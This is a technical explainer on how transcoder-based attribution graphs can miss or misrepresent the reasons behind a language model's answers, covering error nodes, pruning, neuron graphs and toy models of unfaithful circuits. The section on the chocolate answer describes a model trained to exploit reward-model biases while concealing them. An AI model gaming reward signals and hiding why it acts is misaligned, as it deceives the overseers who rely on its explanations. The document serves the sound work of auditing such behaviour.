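0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

For completeness, the answer has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.6, so the score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.69.

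Completeness is higher because it counts the feature's input to the answer as fully explained, even though half of what activated that feature is unknown. The replacement score is usually more relevant for tracing an answer back to a reason.

Ameisen and colleagues compare completeness and replacement scores on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With the cross-layer transcoder, completeness was 0.80 and replacement 0.61. With per-layer transcoders of the same total size, completeness was 0.78 and replacement only 0.37. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) quote these as general results in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, but Ameisen and colleagues list them beside the graphs for this one prompt. In Ameisen and colleagues' averages over 260 prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders also gives the biggest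 improvement.

Shi and colleagues suggest that replacement improves so much more than completeness because cross-layer graphs have shorter paths, with fewer chances to run into an error node. A rough calculation supports them. On the Copenhagen analogy, the average path had 2.3 edges in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If each step backwards avoids an error with probability 0.80 in the first graph and 0.78 in the second, the chances of avoiding errors all the way are

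0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40,

which are close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

But the cross-layer graph for that analogy is shorter because it collapses a chain of features that the original model may use. A graph can therefore get a better replacement score by skipping steps, so a high score is not evidence that the graph has the right steps.

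Scores for open models are now higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The transcoders leave 20–30% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. That is a larger error than on Anthropic's 18-layer model, yet the graph scores are better. The models and prompts differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they do show that one cannot infer the graph scores from the reconstruction error.

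*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* computed both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, using sparse autoencoders whose features cover whole turns. Both scores rose as the conversations got longer. The paper leaves the explanation open. Longer conversations could spread the computation over more features, or the tokens themselves could account for less of the influence.

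Shi and colleagues also note that Lindsey and colleagues judged their graphs to give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure is a personal judgement, and difficulties other than reconstruction error contributed to it. It is still a useful corrective to a completeness score of 0.95, because it reflects how often people understood how the model reached its answer.

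### Why an average cannot locate a reason

These averages cannot show whether a particular reason affected a particular answer through the computation that the transcoder missed, because a 21.7% error could include all of the reason's effect or none of it.

The size of an activation is a poor guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representation of a concept into a few directions that make particular words more likely and the remainder. The first part typically held only 6–7% of the variance. But when the researchers swapped it for the same part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues know of no replication. The experiment did not test what transcoders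 miss, but it shows that a substitute could in principle reproduce over 90% of the variance in a representation and still omit most of what affects the answer.

An error can also look large and do no harm. In an experiment by Braun and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues also describe, a sparse autoencoder used 593 features for the direction with the highest variance at one point in the model. An error in that direction would have looked large, but changing the direction after the first token had no effect on what the model did. A sparse autoencoder trained to preserve the model's behaviour used only two features for it.

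Errors are also spread unevenly across prompts. The clearest example is the malware request, which has error nodes on almost every scrambled word (such as "EtEIaFTxLRS"). Ameisen and colleagues were not very surprised, because the prompt is so unlike the transcoder's training text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports the same tendency in sparse autoencoders, where unusual inputs take more features to describe and often have larger reconstruction errors.

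A failure like this barely changes the average replacement score. If 259 prompts scored 0.61 and one scored 0, the average would be 0.608. Yet graphs are most likely to fail when a model has refused a strange request or complied with a disguised one, which is also when people are especially likely to question its stated reason.

It is better to compute the scores for the prompt in question, as Ameisen and colleagues do to flag prompts on which the method performs badly. For a stated reason, the location of the error nodes also matters. Large errors on the words that express the relevant consideration are a strong warning that the graph may be missing the reason's influence, whatever the score for the whole graph. Small errors there are mildly reassuring, though the size of an error on one prompt does not limit how much that error would change if the reason were absent.

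### What the residual contains

A reason could act through the errors only if they were more than random noise. The evidence suggests that they have a good deal of structure, though most of that evidence comes from sparse autoencoders and so applies to transcoders only by analogy.

Experiments in 2024 found that replacing a model's activation with its reconstruction changed the next-token predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstruction errors may have this larger effect because the reconstruction omits something the model uses, or because it adds something harmful.

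*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, tried to separate these possibilities by using linear regression to predict the error from the original activation. The regression predicted about half of the error itself and over 90% of its size. Shi and colleagues add that "about half" is an average over the entries of the error, and that the figure ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the autoencoder.

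The predictable part behaves more like features that the autoencoder has not yet learned. It shrinks as autoencoders get larger, while the unpredictable part stays about the same size. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part, the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and produced features that were harder to interpret. They suggest that some of this part is "introduced error", which comes from the autoencoder rather than the model. If they are right, only some of the residual could hold a missing reason. But both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to their size, and a predictable error is not necessarily interpretable.

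Experiments on circuits show more directly how much can depend on the errors. Shi and colleagues review work by Marks and colleagues (2025), who built circuits from sparse-autoencoder features to explain how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They measured faithfulness by keeping the circuit and setting everything outside it to its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit does the task as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything set to average. Circuits of about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, but the smaller circuits that the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

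The exact figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is hard to estimate from a model with 70 million parameters. But in that smaller model, the interpreted circuits gave a sensible account of how the task works and recovered only about a fifth of the performance. The features that people can easily explain may leave out most of what the model needs, so failing to find a reason among them is weak evidence that the model did not use it.

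Larger dictionaries of features reduce the error, but with diminishing returns. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

where d is the number of features. By this formula, going from 16,000 features to a million reduces the unexplained share from about 31% to 22%, and no number of features would bring it below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and Shi and colleagues stress that nobody has proved that it exists for other methods. A more practical concern is that larger autoencoders mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. A bigger dictionary might therefore improve the average considerably without making a prompt like the scrambled malware request much easier to read.

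Anthropic's interpretability team, which invented attribution graphs, is also no longer concentrating on this problem. It has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts and towards work that helps with safety sooner (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Graphs built from the model's own neurons

A graph does not need a transcoder at all. An MLP layer's output is, apart from a possible constant, the sum

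y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where each a is a neuron's activation and each w is the fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream. If the nodes are neurons and the graph includes all of them, there is no reconstruction error and no need for error nodes. The nodes are also parts of the original model, so nobody has to ask whether a trained substitute reached the same output by another route.

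Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used neurons as a baseline for comparison with transcoders. They set neurons with low activations to zero, because stronger activations are easier to interpret, and found that transcoders gave substantially better results. Arora, Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons.

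The old objection to explaining a model neuron by neuron was that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is mostly wrong. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and estimates that roughly 90% of these units in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

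Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" in two unrelated settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only what activates it and leaves out the name. Someone searching a graph for a node labeled "John" would therefore miss it, so using neurons does not solve the problem of labels, even if most of them turn out to be understandable.

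A full graph of neurons is also too large to read, and once researchers drop the weaker neurons, some of the computation is missing again. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested how many neurons could be dropped from a Qwen model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

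inneratom-ai then allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needed fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the further question of how far such results depend on the prompts that researchers use. The 2.9% is also an average, so it has the same weakness as a replacement score: the discarded neurons may matter very little on most tokens and a great deal on one.

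A discarded neuron is a much smaller problem than an error node, because researchers can put it back in the graph, look at when it is active, and switch it off in the original model. In a neuron graph of the malware request, they could examine all of the MLP computation on the scrambled words, although neuron descriptions based on ordinary text might be unreliable for such input.

Neurons can also make the edges less exact. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is roughly the product of two readings of the residual stream, one of which acts as a gate. Suppose one source contributes 2 to the gate and 3 to the other reading, and a second source contributes 1 to each. The activation is (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 12. The first source alone would give 6 and the second alone would give 1, so the remaining 5 comes from their combination. Transcoder features avoid this because their inputs add up.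 Arora and colleagues use gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes, but removing a source can have a different effect. A neuron graph has no MLP reconstruction error, but its edge sizes may be approximate.

If the graph treats attention patterns and normalization as fixed, it will miss reasons that affect the answer through them. A graph can also miss a reason that works by keeping a neuron switched off. A reason could also be spread over many neurons, affecting the answer through dozens of small contributions, none of which would stand out in a graph. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts.

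In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues avoid a trained substitute in a different way, by splitting the weights of a model with about 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple components that together reproduce the originals. Only some components should matter on any given input, and the training aims to ensure that removing any combination of the others doesn't affect the output. Shi and colleagues report that this only partly worked, because a deliberate search still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output. This is a problem for any method that makes a graph readable by discarding its weakest parts, since parts that look negligible individually can matter a lot together.

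## What pruning removes from the graph

Published graphs have gaps from pruning as well as from transcoder errors. To make a graph readable, researchers discard most of what the features capture. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. This can remove a stated reason from the graph even if the transcoder captured it well.

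### How the pruning algorithm works

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the answer along all paths, which it takes from the matrix B used to compute the completeness and replacement scores. It keeps nodes from the top of the ranking until they account for a set share of the total influence (80% by default), then removes the rest, whatever they represent.

The second stage prunes edges. An edge's score is its share of the target node's input, multiplied by the target's influence on the answer. If an edge supplies 5% of the input to a feature with an influence of 0.1, its score is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total score. A node can survive the first stage because it has many weak outgoing edges, then lose most of those edges in the second. A reader might therefore find a node for the stated reason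 but no path from it to the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds "arbitrary" and say they set them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret. Ranking features by influence is sensible, because on 20 prompts a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the answer did. But effects that fall outside the top 80% can still matter.

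For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they give the results of four thresholds:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls because pruned nodes count as errors in this calculation. The table also shows roughly how small a node must be to be pruned. The 82 nodes pruned between 0.9 and 0.8 share about 10% of the influence, an average of 0.12% each. The next 28 average about 0.36% each. On this prompt, a node with 0.2% of the influence would be close to the default cutoff.

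The same threshold can leave graphs of very different sizes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Its denser graphs had about 585 features at a threshold of 0.7, while the acronym graph has 27 nodes at the same threshold. A reader therefore can't tell from the threshold alone how small an effect a graph could show.

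Some features are left out before pruning begins. To save time and memory, researchers often build a graph backwards from the answer. They trace the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far and stop at a fixed number of features, such as the 7,500 in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen and colleagues' version of this method treats nodes it has not yet traced as errors, which have no inputs. A consideration that acts through many weak features may look less influential than it is, because the search hasn't reached those features.

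### How forty weak features can disappear together

Suppose a graph has 210 nodes. Fifty of them carry 1.6% of the influence each, for a total of 80%. Another 40 are features related to the stated reason, which carry 0.2% each, for a total of 8%. The remaining 120 carry 0.1% each. At the default threshold, the algorithm keeps the top 50 nodes and removes all 40 features related to the stated reason. If a single feature carried that 8%, it would be the most influential node in the graph, five times as strong as any other.

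The total of 8% is accurate only if the 40 features act in parallel. If some of them work by activating others, the sum counts the same path more than once and overstates their combined influence.

Feature splitting makes this kind of dispersal likely. Training often produces several narrow features where a person would expect one broad feature, which is why Ameisen and colleagues found no general "say during" feature. They also report that features seemed to become less general as the transcoder got larger. Larger transcoders leave less of the computation in error nodes, but they may also split a consideration into smaller pieces that are easier to prune.

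How a concept splits can depend on the training run. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counted how many transcoder features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B had a close match in another training run with a different random starting point. The share fell from roughly 30% with about 32,000 features to about 2% with a million, though those matched features accounted for 14% of feature activations in the larger transcoder. Randomness in training may therefore partly determine whether any one piece of a reason is strong enough to survive pruning.

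A feature also has a separate node for each position where it is active. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar edges each time. Eight features active on five tokens each would make 40 nodes.

Adding up the influence of weak features can still underestimate them if they work in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, define the synergy of two features b and c as

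M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M measures how much of the model's original behaviour the features restore. In a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a feature for words beginning with J fell just below their cutoff. It had positive synergy with a feature for given names, so the two did more together than their separate effects would suggest. It had negative synergy with a feature for "Jacob", probably because the two carry overlapping information. Such redundancy also helps explain why switching off a single feature often had no effect. On average, only about 255 features in Llama and 185 in Gemma-2-2B had any effect on their own.

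Chen and colleagues also measured how well small circuits perform when a model predicts which of two names comes next. With 50 features per prompt, their best circuits recovered 30% of Llama's preference for the right name over the wrong one, and 34% of Gemma's. With 200 features, they recovered 43% and 55%. Transcoder errors may explain some of the remaining gap, but the improvement came from features that the smaller circuits had left out.

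A similar long tail appears without transcoders. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, keeping only the largest contributions from attention heads and MLP layers. About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely next token. About 1% recovered 40–60% of the probability across all tokens, and further improvements required much larger subgraphs. So a small graph can reproduce the model's answer while omitting much of what determined how likely that answer was. A consideration that raised an answer's probability from 60% to 80% could have acted entirely through the omitted part.

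### What grouping by hand hides and restores

Grouping features into supernodes can make a reason visible again when it is spread across many features. In the graph for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit because all three promote the same later features and the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. To connect two supernodes, they add up the edges from all the source features to each target feature, then take a weighted average of these sums over the targets. In the invented graph, grouping would turn 40 barely visible features into one prominent box.

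Researchers can only group features that are still in the graph, and they have to recognize that the features belong together. One feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. A search for labels that mention Jordan could easily miss it.

Hand-made supernodes usually contain only some of the features that could belong in them. Patel and colleagues had a language model group features in 15 graphs that people had already annotated. The annotators had grouped about 34 features per graph, with around five in each supernode. When the language model considered every feature in the pruned graph, it grouped about 208, with around 26 in each supernode. Most of the additional features joined existing groups, and the larger groups did at least as well on automated tests of interpretability.

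The procedure still favours influential features. The language model forms its first groups from the 50 most influential features and rarely creates a new group from the rest. The 40 features in the invented example all rank below the top 50, so they might remain ungrouped even if they survived pruning.

Heavy pruning seems to be less of a problem when the step in question would be central to the task. Patel and colleagues tried 100 questions like the one about Dallas and kept only the 40–80 strongest features. The language model found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others the features were present but ungrouped, and in one the pruned graph contained no such features. The method did less well on arithmetic, where the supernode labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation. It would therefore be a poor way to look for a carried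 1.

Grouping can also hide a pathway that was visible before. *ADAG* (2026), which describes another automatic method, reports that features with similar inputs often have opposing effects on the output. If one feature adds 4 to a score and another subtracts 4, a supernode containing both could appear to have no effect. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes the same problem in image-generating diffusion models when a feature's nodes are combined across positions. The total stays exact, but it can hide cancellations between positions. Ameisen and colleagues try to group features whose effects have the same sign, but they found no automatic method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

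Researchers' interests also shape what remains. Lindsey and colleagues tagged some important nodes so that pruning would keep them. This makes the graphs easier to explore, but it protects only the mechanisms the researchers had noticed. They also concentrate on "interesting" parts of the computation. In addition problems, many features represent only that the prompt is about maths. If a model's stated reason for giving a number was that the question was arithmetic, that reason would probably be right, but a simplified diagram might have no box for it.

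### The chocolate answer

A pathway can also survive pruning but look too weak to matter. This happened in the graph for the model that recommended chocolate for soup. Other researchers had trained this model on fictional documents about a study of reward models' biases, then trained it to act on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The pathway for its reward-model features was weak, but negatively steering those features changed the answer to "vegetables".

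Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary text, was active almost exclusively on discussions of the fictional study or its biases. They also tested it on 100 short questions and statements. The feature was active on all 100 when they were formatted as messages to an AI assistant, but on only one without that format. The researchers identified several related features and treated them as a group.

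In the graph for the soup question, these bias features promoted "Chocolate" both directly and through features for baking ingredients. The stronger support came from features for herbs and other recipe contexts unrelated to chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training gave the model a built-in tendency to mention chocolate in any recipe, in addition to its general tendency to produce what reward models score highly.

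The steering experiment doesn't show that the answer would have changed if the bias features had been absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chocolate scores 10, vegetables score 9.5, and the bias features contribute 0.4 to chocolate's score. Removing them leaves chocolate ahead at 9.6. Reversing their activation subtracts 0.8, which lowers chocolate to 9.2 and changes the answer to vegetables. If the bias features had contributed 0.6, removing them would have been enough to change the answer. The reported result is compatible with both possibilities. The steering may also have worked partly through routes missing from the graph, so the result can't confirm that the weak edges were accurate.

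*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* provides cleaner evidence that a small share of influence can matter, because it tests features by setting them to zero. Qwen-3 models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", choosing between "a" and "an" before naming the profession. Features for the planned word, such as "accountant", carried a fairly small proportion of the influence on this choice, probably because many other features promoted both "a" and "an". Setting the planning features to zero still made the models worse at choosing "an", while zeroing random features only occasionally harmed performance.

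Cancellation can also make an important input look small. If a feature receives inputs of 20, −18 and 2, they sum to 4. The input of 2 gets only 5% of the influence, because the absolute values add up to 40, but removing it would halve the feature's activation.

### Searching the graph before pruning it

A researcher testing for a missing reason would do better to start with the unpruned graph and report any cap on the number of traced features. They should decide which features would count as evidence of the reason before looking at how strongly those features affect the answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used an explicit rule to identify planning features. Each had to be active at the end of the prompt and either promote the planned word or have that word in 5 of its 10 most strongly activating texts.

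More abstract reasons need a broader search. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by their activity on related prompts, which could help find relevant features with misleading labels.

The next step is to calculate how much influence reaches the answer through any of the candidate features, counting each path once. One way is to delete all the candidates, leave the other edges as they are, and measure how much influence disappears. Paths that start at error nodes should count as well as those that start at tokens. Otherwise, a candidate whose inputs are unexplained would seem to contribute nothing. Influence calculated from absolute values doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, so the researcher should report positive and negative effects separately.

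If there is an obvious alternative answer, it may help to trace back from the difference between the two answers' scores. For 36+59, someone who forgot to carry the 1 would get 85, so the relevant difference is between the scores for "95" and "85". Features that promote both numbers equally would then cancel out, leaving those that promote one more than the other.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the calculation at several thresholds. For the invented graph with 40 weak features, the results would be:

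| Node threshold | Features for the reason | Combined influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.84 | 20 | 4% |
| 0.88 | 40 | 8% |
| No pruning | 40 | 8% |

Someone who looked only at the graph pruned at the default threshold could truthfully report that it contained no feature for the stated reason. If the candidate features' combined influence had instead stayed near zero without pruning, and the list of candidates was good, pruning would not plausibly explain the missing pathway.

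## Toy models in which the true mechanism is known

Nobody knows the correct attribution graph for a large language model, so it is hard to prove that a particular graph has left out a step. If researchers choose the weights of a small network, they know its mechanism in advance and can compare it with the one a transcoder learns. Two such experiments show that a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs by a different mechanism. The graph can then lack a step even though its error nodes are empty and nobody has pruned it.

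### A feature that memorizes an input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, studied a one-layer network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one neuron handles positive values of x and the other handles negative values. Each neuron responds to only one number. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these neurons.

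Olah then changed the transcoder's training data so that 5% of the examples were the same input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The network was unchanged and does not treat p specially, but the transcoder learned a feature that detects p and writes out all three 1s together. Its features for the three separate numbers also shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

The sparsity penalty favors memorizing p because the memorizing feature handles p with one active feature, while handling it the network's way takes three. If p makes up 5% of the examples, memorizing it reduces the average number of active features per example by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. This lowers the total penalty more when p is more common or the penalty is heavier, which fits Olah's finding that the product of p's frequency and the penalty's weight controls whether memorizing features form.

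The memorizing feature has the form

ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b)

and it adds its activation to each of the first three outputs. Suppose λ is 2 and b is 5. On p, the activation is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so the transcoder returns 1, 1, 1, exactly as the network does. If only one of the three numbers is 1 and the others are 0, the sum inside the brackets is 2 − 5 = −3 and the feature stays off.

An attribution graph for p would have no error at these outputs and would show all three inputs feeding one feature, which feeds all three outputs. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first output is 1 partly because the second input is 1. If the network could talk and claimed to have recognized p from memory, the graph would appear to confirm that false claim. So an unfaithful transcoder can make a false reason look correct, as well as hide a true one.

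### Matching how the outputs change

The two mechanisms give the same outputs on p but different outputs once the input changes. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the network's first three outputs become 1.1, 1, 1. The memorizing feature's activation becomes 2 × 3.1 − 5 = 1.2, so the transcoder returns 1.2, 1.2, 1.2.

The Jacobian records this kind of difference. It is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three inputs and outputs on p, the network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the transcoder's has a 2 in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty for the squared difference between the two:

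‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Calculating whole Jacobians would take too much computation for a large layer, so the training multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results. On average, this gives the same penalty up to a constant. In the toy example, it removed the memorizing feature, but some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate.

Olah also describes ways Jacobian matching could go wrong. A transcoder can learn barely active features with very steep slopes, which brings its Jacobian closer to the target without making its mechanism more accurate. A perfect match might also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other purposes, the Jacobian will contain one large component for that concept and nine small ones for the other purposes. A good transcoder should probably ignore the small ones. Olah presents all of this as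 preliminary and low-confidence.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has since measured how well the Jacobians match in real models. A score of 1 means two Jacobians have the same pattern, and 0 means their patterns are unrelated. In Gemma 3 4B, the score was about 0.3. Nearly all of the match came from features that copy a single neuron, and the other features alone scored only about 0.05. The memorizing feature above would score 0.58 on p, though scores for a three-by-three table and a real layer are not directly comparable. Given Olah's point about concepts that share neurons, even a good transcoder should score below 1, but 0.3 is low enough that good reconstruction is only weak evidence that a transcoder has captured the mechanism. The paper tested only the response to very small changes, so the match could be better or worse under larger interventions.

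### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder cannot differ much from the original model, because it must reproduce the real activations after every layer. Similarly, if two sorting programs hold the same data in memory after every step, they are probably running the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom. It must still produce the right output for each layer, but it can compute a later layer's output using features that read only from an earlier layer.

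Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network to test whether this freedom causes trouble. It has two MLP layers and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

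e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so we know exactly what each part of the network represents.

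Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on the network's 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced its outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the real mechanism. Its second layer took the values e to h as input and was active only when the whole expression was true. The cross-layer transcoder had 32 features available in each layer, but under enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs, acting as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and set the intermediate and final values directly. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values.

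Take the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1. In the network, e and g are both 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A simplified version of the transcoder's feature for this combination is

F = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 4 − 3 = 1 here and 0 on the other 15 inputs. It writes a 1 to e and g in the first layer's output, and a 1 to i in the second layer's output.

| | Original network | Cross-layer transcoder |
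|---|---|---|
| What feeds i | e and g, contributing 1 each | F, contributing 1 |
| Value of i | 1 | 1 |
| Value of i if e and g cannot reach the second layer | 0 | 1 |

The attribution graph for this input has an edge from each of the four inputs to F and one from F to i. The transcoder still writes the correct values for e and g, but none of its features read them. The graph therefore has no pathway from "a and b differ" to the answer, although the network's answer depends entirely on that step and its counterpart for c and d.

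None of the problems in earlier sections can explain the missing pathway. The network has no attention layers, and the reconstruction error is zero. If the inputs count as tokens, the graph would get perfect completeness and replacement scores.

### Why writing to more layers is cheap

The sparsity penalty may not discourage a lookup table, even though a lookup table usually needs more features than a step-by-step calculation. The penalty applies only to active features, and a lookup table can have thousands of entries with only one active at a time. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder also has a separate decoder for each layer it writes to, and Lange and colleagues argue that extra decoders add almost nothing to the penalty.

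In the formula that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for one feature is proportional to

tanh(c × ‖W‖ × a)

where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant and ‖W‖ is the length of all its decoders joined into one long list. If a feature has N decoders of length 1, the joined list has a length of only √N. A feature that writes to nine layers therefore has a decoder length of 3, while nine separate features have a total of 9.

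The tanh function further reduces the penalty for extra decoders, because it flattens out as its input grows. If c and a are both 1, the penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 for a feature with one decoder and tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 for a feature with two. The second decoder adds about 0.13, whereas a second feature would add 0.76. In transcoders that limit the number of active features directly, extra decoders add no penalty.

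Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy, which they have not tested, is to add up the lengths of the decoders instead of joining the decoders and taking a single length. Another researcher who tried this informally on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This may be because the added penalty for a second decoder is still small. With two decoders, the total penalty becomes tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, so the second decoder adds 0.20 instead of 0.13, which is only about a quarter of the penalty for a new feature. Allowing each feature to write only to the next few layers might work better. It would prevent the longest jumps, although a feature could still skip a step within that range.

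### Merging repeated work and skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to simplify the graph. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so a model must keep amplifying information that later layers will use. Per-layer transcoders show this as a series of nearly identical features, and if they miss one, the reader can no longer trace the path back. A cross-layer transcoder can replace the series with one feature.

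In the Copenhagen analogy, one could reasonably merge the seven Copenhagen features in Ameisen and colleagues' per-layer graph, since this loses little that matters for the answer. But one probably should not merge away the step in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other, because Denmark is a different concept from Copenhagen and is also the answer. If the original model relies on this reinforcement, the cross-layer graph leaves out how the model got from the city to the country.

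Lange and colleagues propose breaking the link between layers to test whether several layers are jointly building up one feature or a later layer depends on something an earlier layer computed. The behaviour should survive in the first case, because each layer makes its own contribution, but it should disappear in the second, as it does in the toy network. They also suggest checking whether the earlier and later features point in clearly different directions in the residual stream.

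### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If the penalty encourages early features to take over computation from later ones, cross-layer transcoders for real models should be unusually active in the first layer. Lange and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small under otherwise matched conditions, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the number of active features was similar across layers, so the pattern does not simply reflect the structure of GPT-2's activations.

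This imbalance is not universal. Neuronpedia's review describes cross-layer transcoders in which the number of active features generally rose through the model and then fell sharply in the last few layers. The training methods differed, and it is unclear which difference matters. A transcoder could also skip some steps without an overall imbalance.

Lange and colleagues compared the graphs themselves for Gemma 2 2B. They added up the positive edges and calculated what share came from features in the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. With per-layer transcoders, the share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. They report 60 prompts in their description and 45 in the results caption. Either number is enough to show a difference this large, but the two sets of transcoders came from different projects, so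 the transcoder design may not be the only cause.

Gemma 2 2B has memorized the MIT software licence, and after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" it predicts "sell". The per-layer graph for this prompt contains one group of features that promotes forms of the word "sell" and another that responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they make "sell" almost certain. On this account, the model uses its general knowledge of grammar to predict a present-tense verb and its memory of the licence to choose which one.

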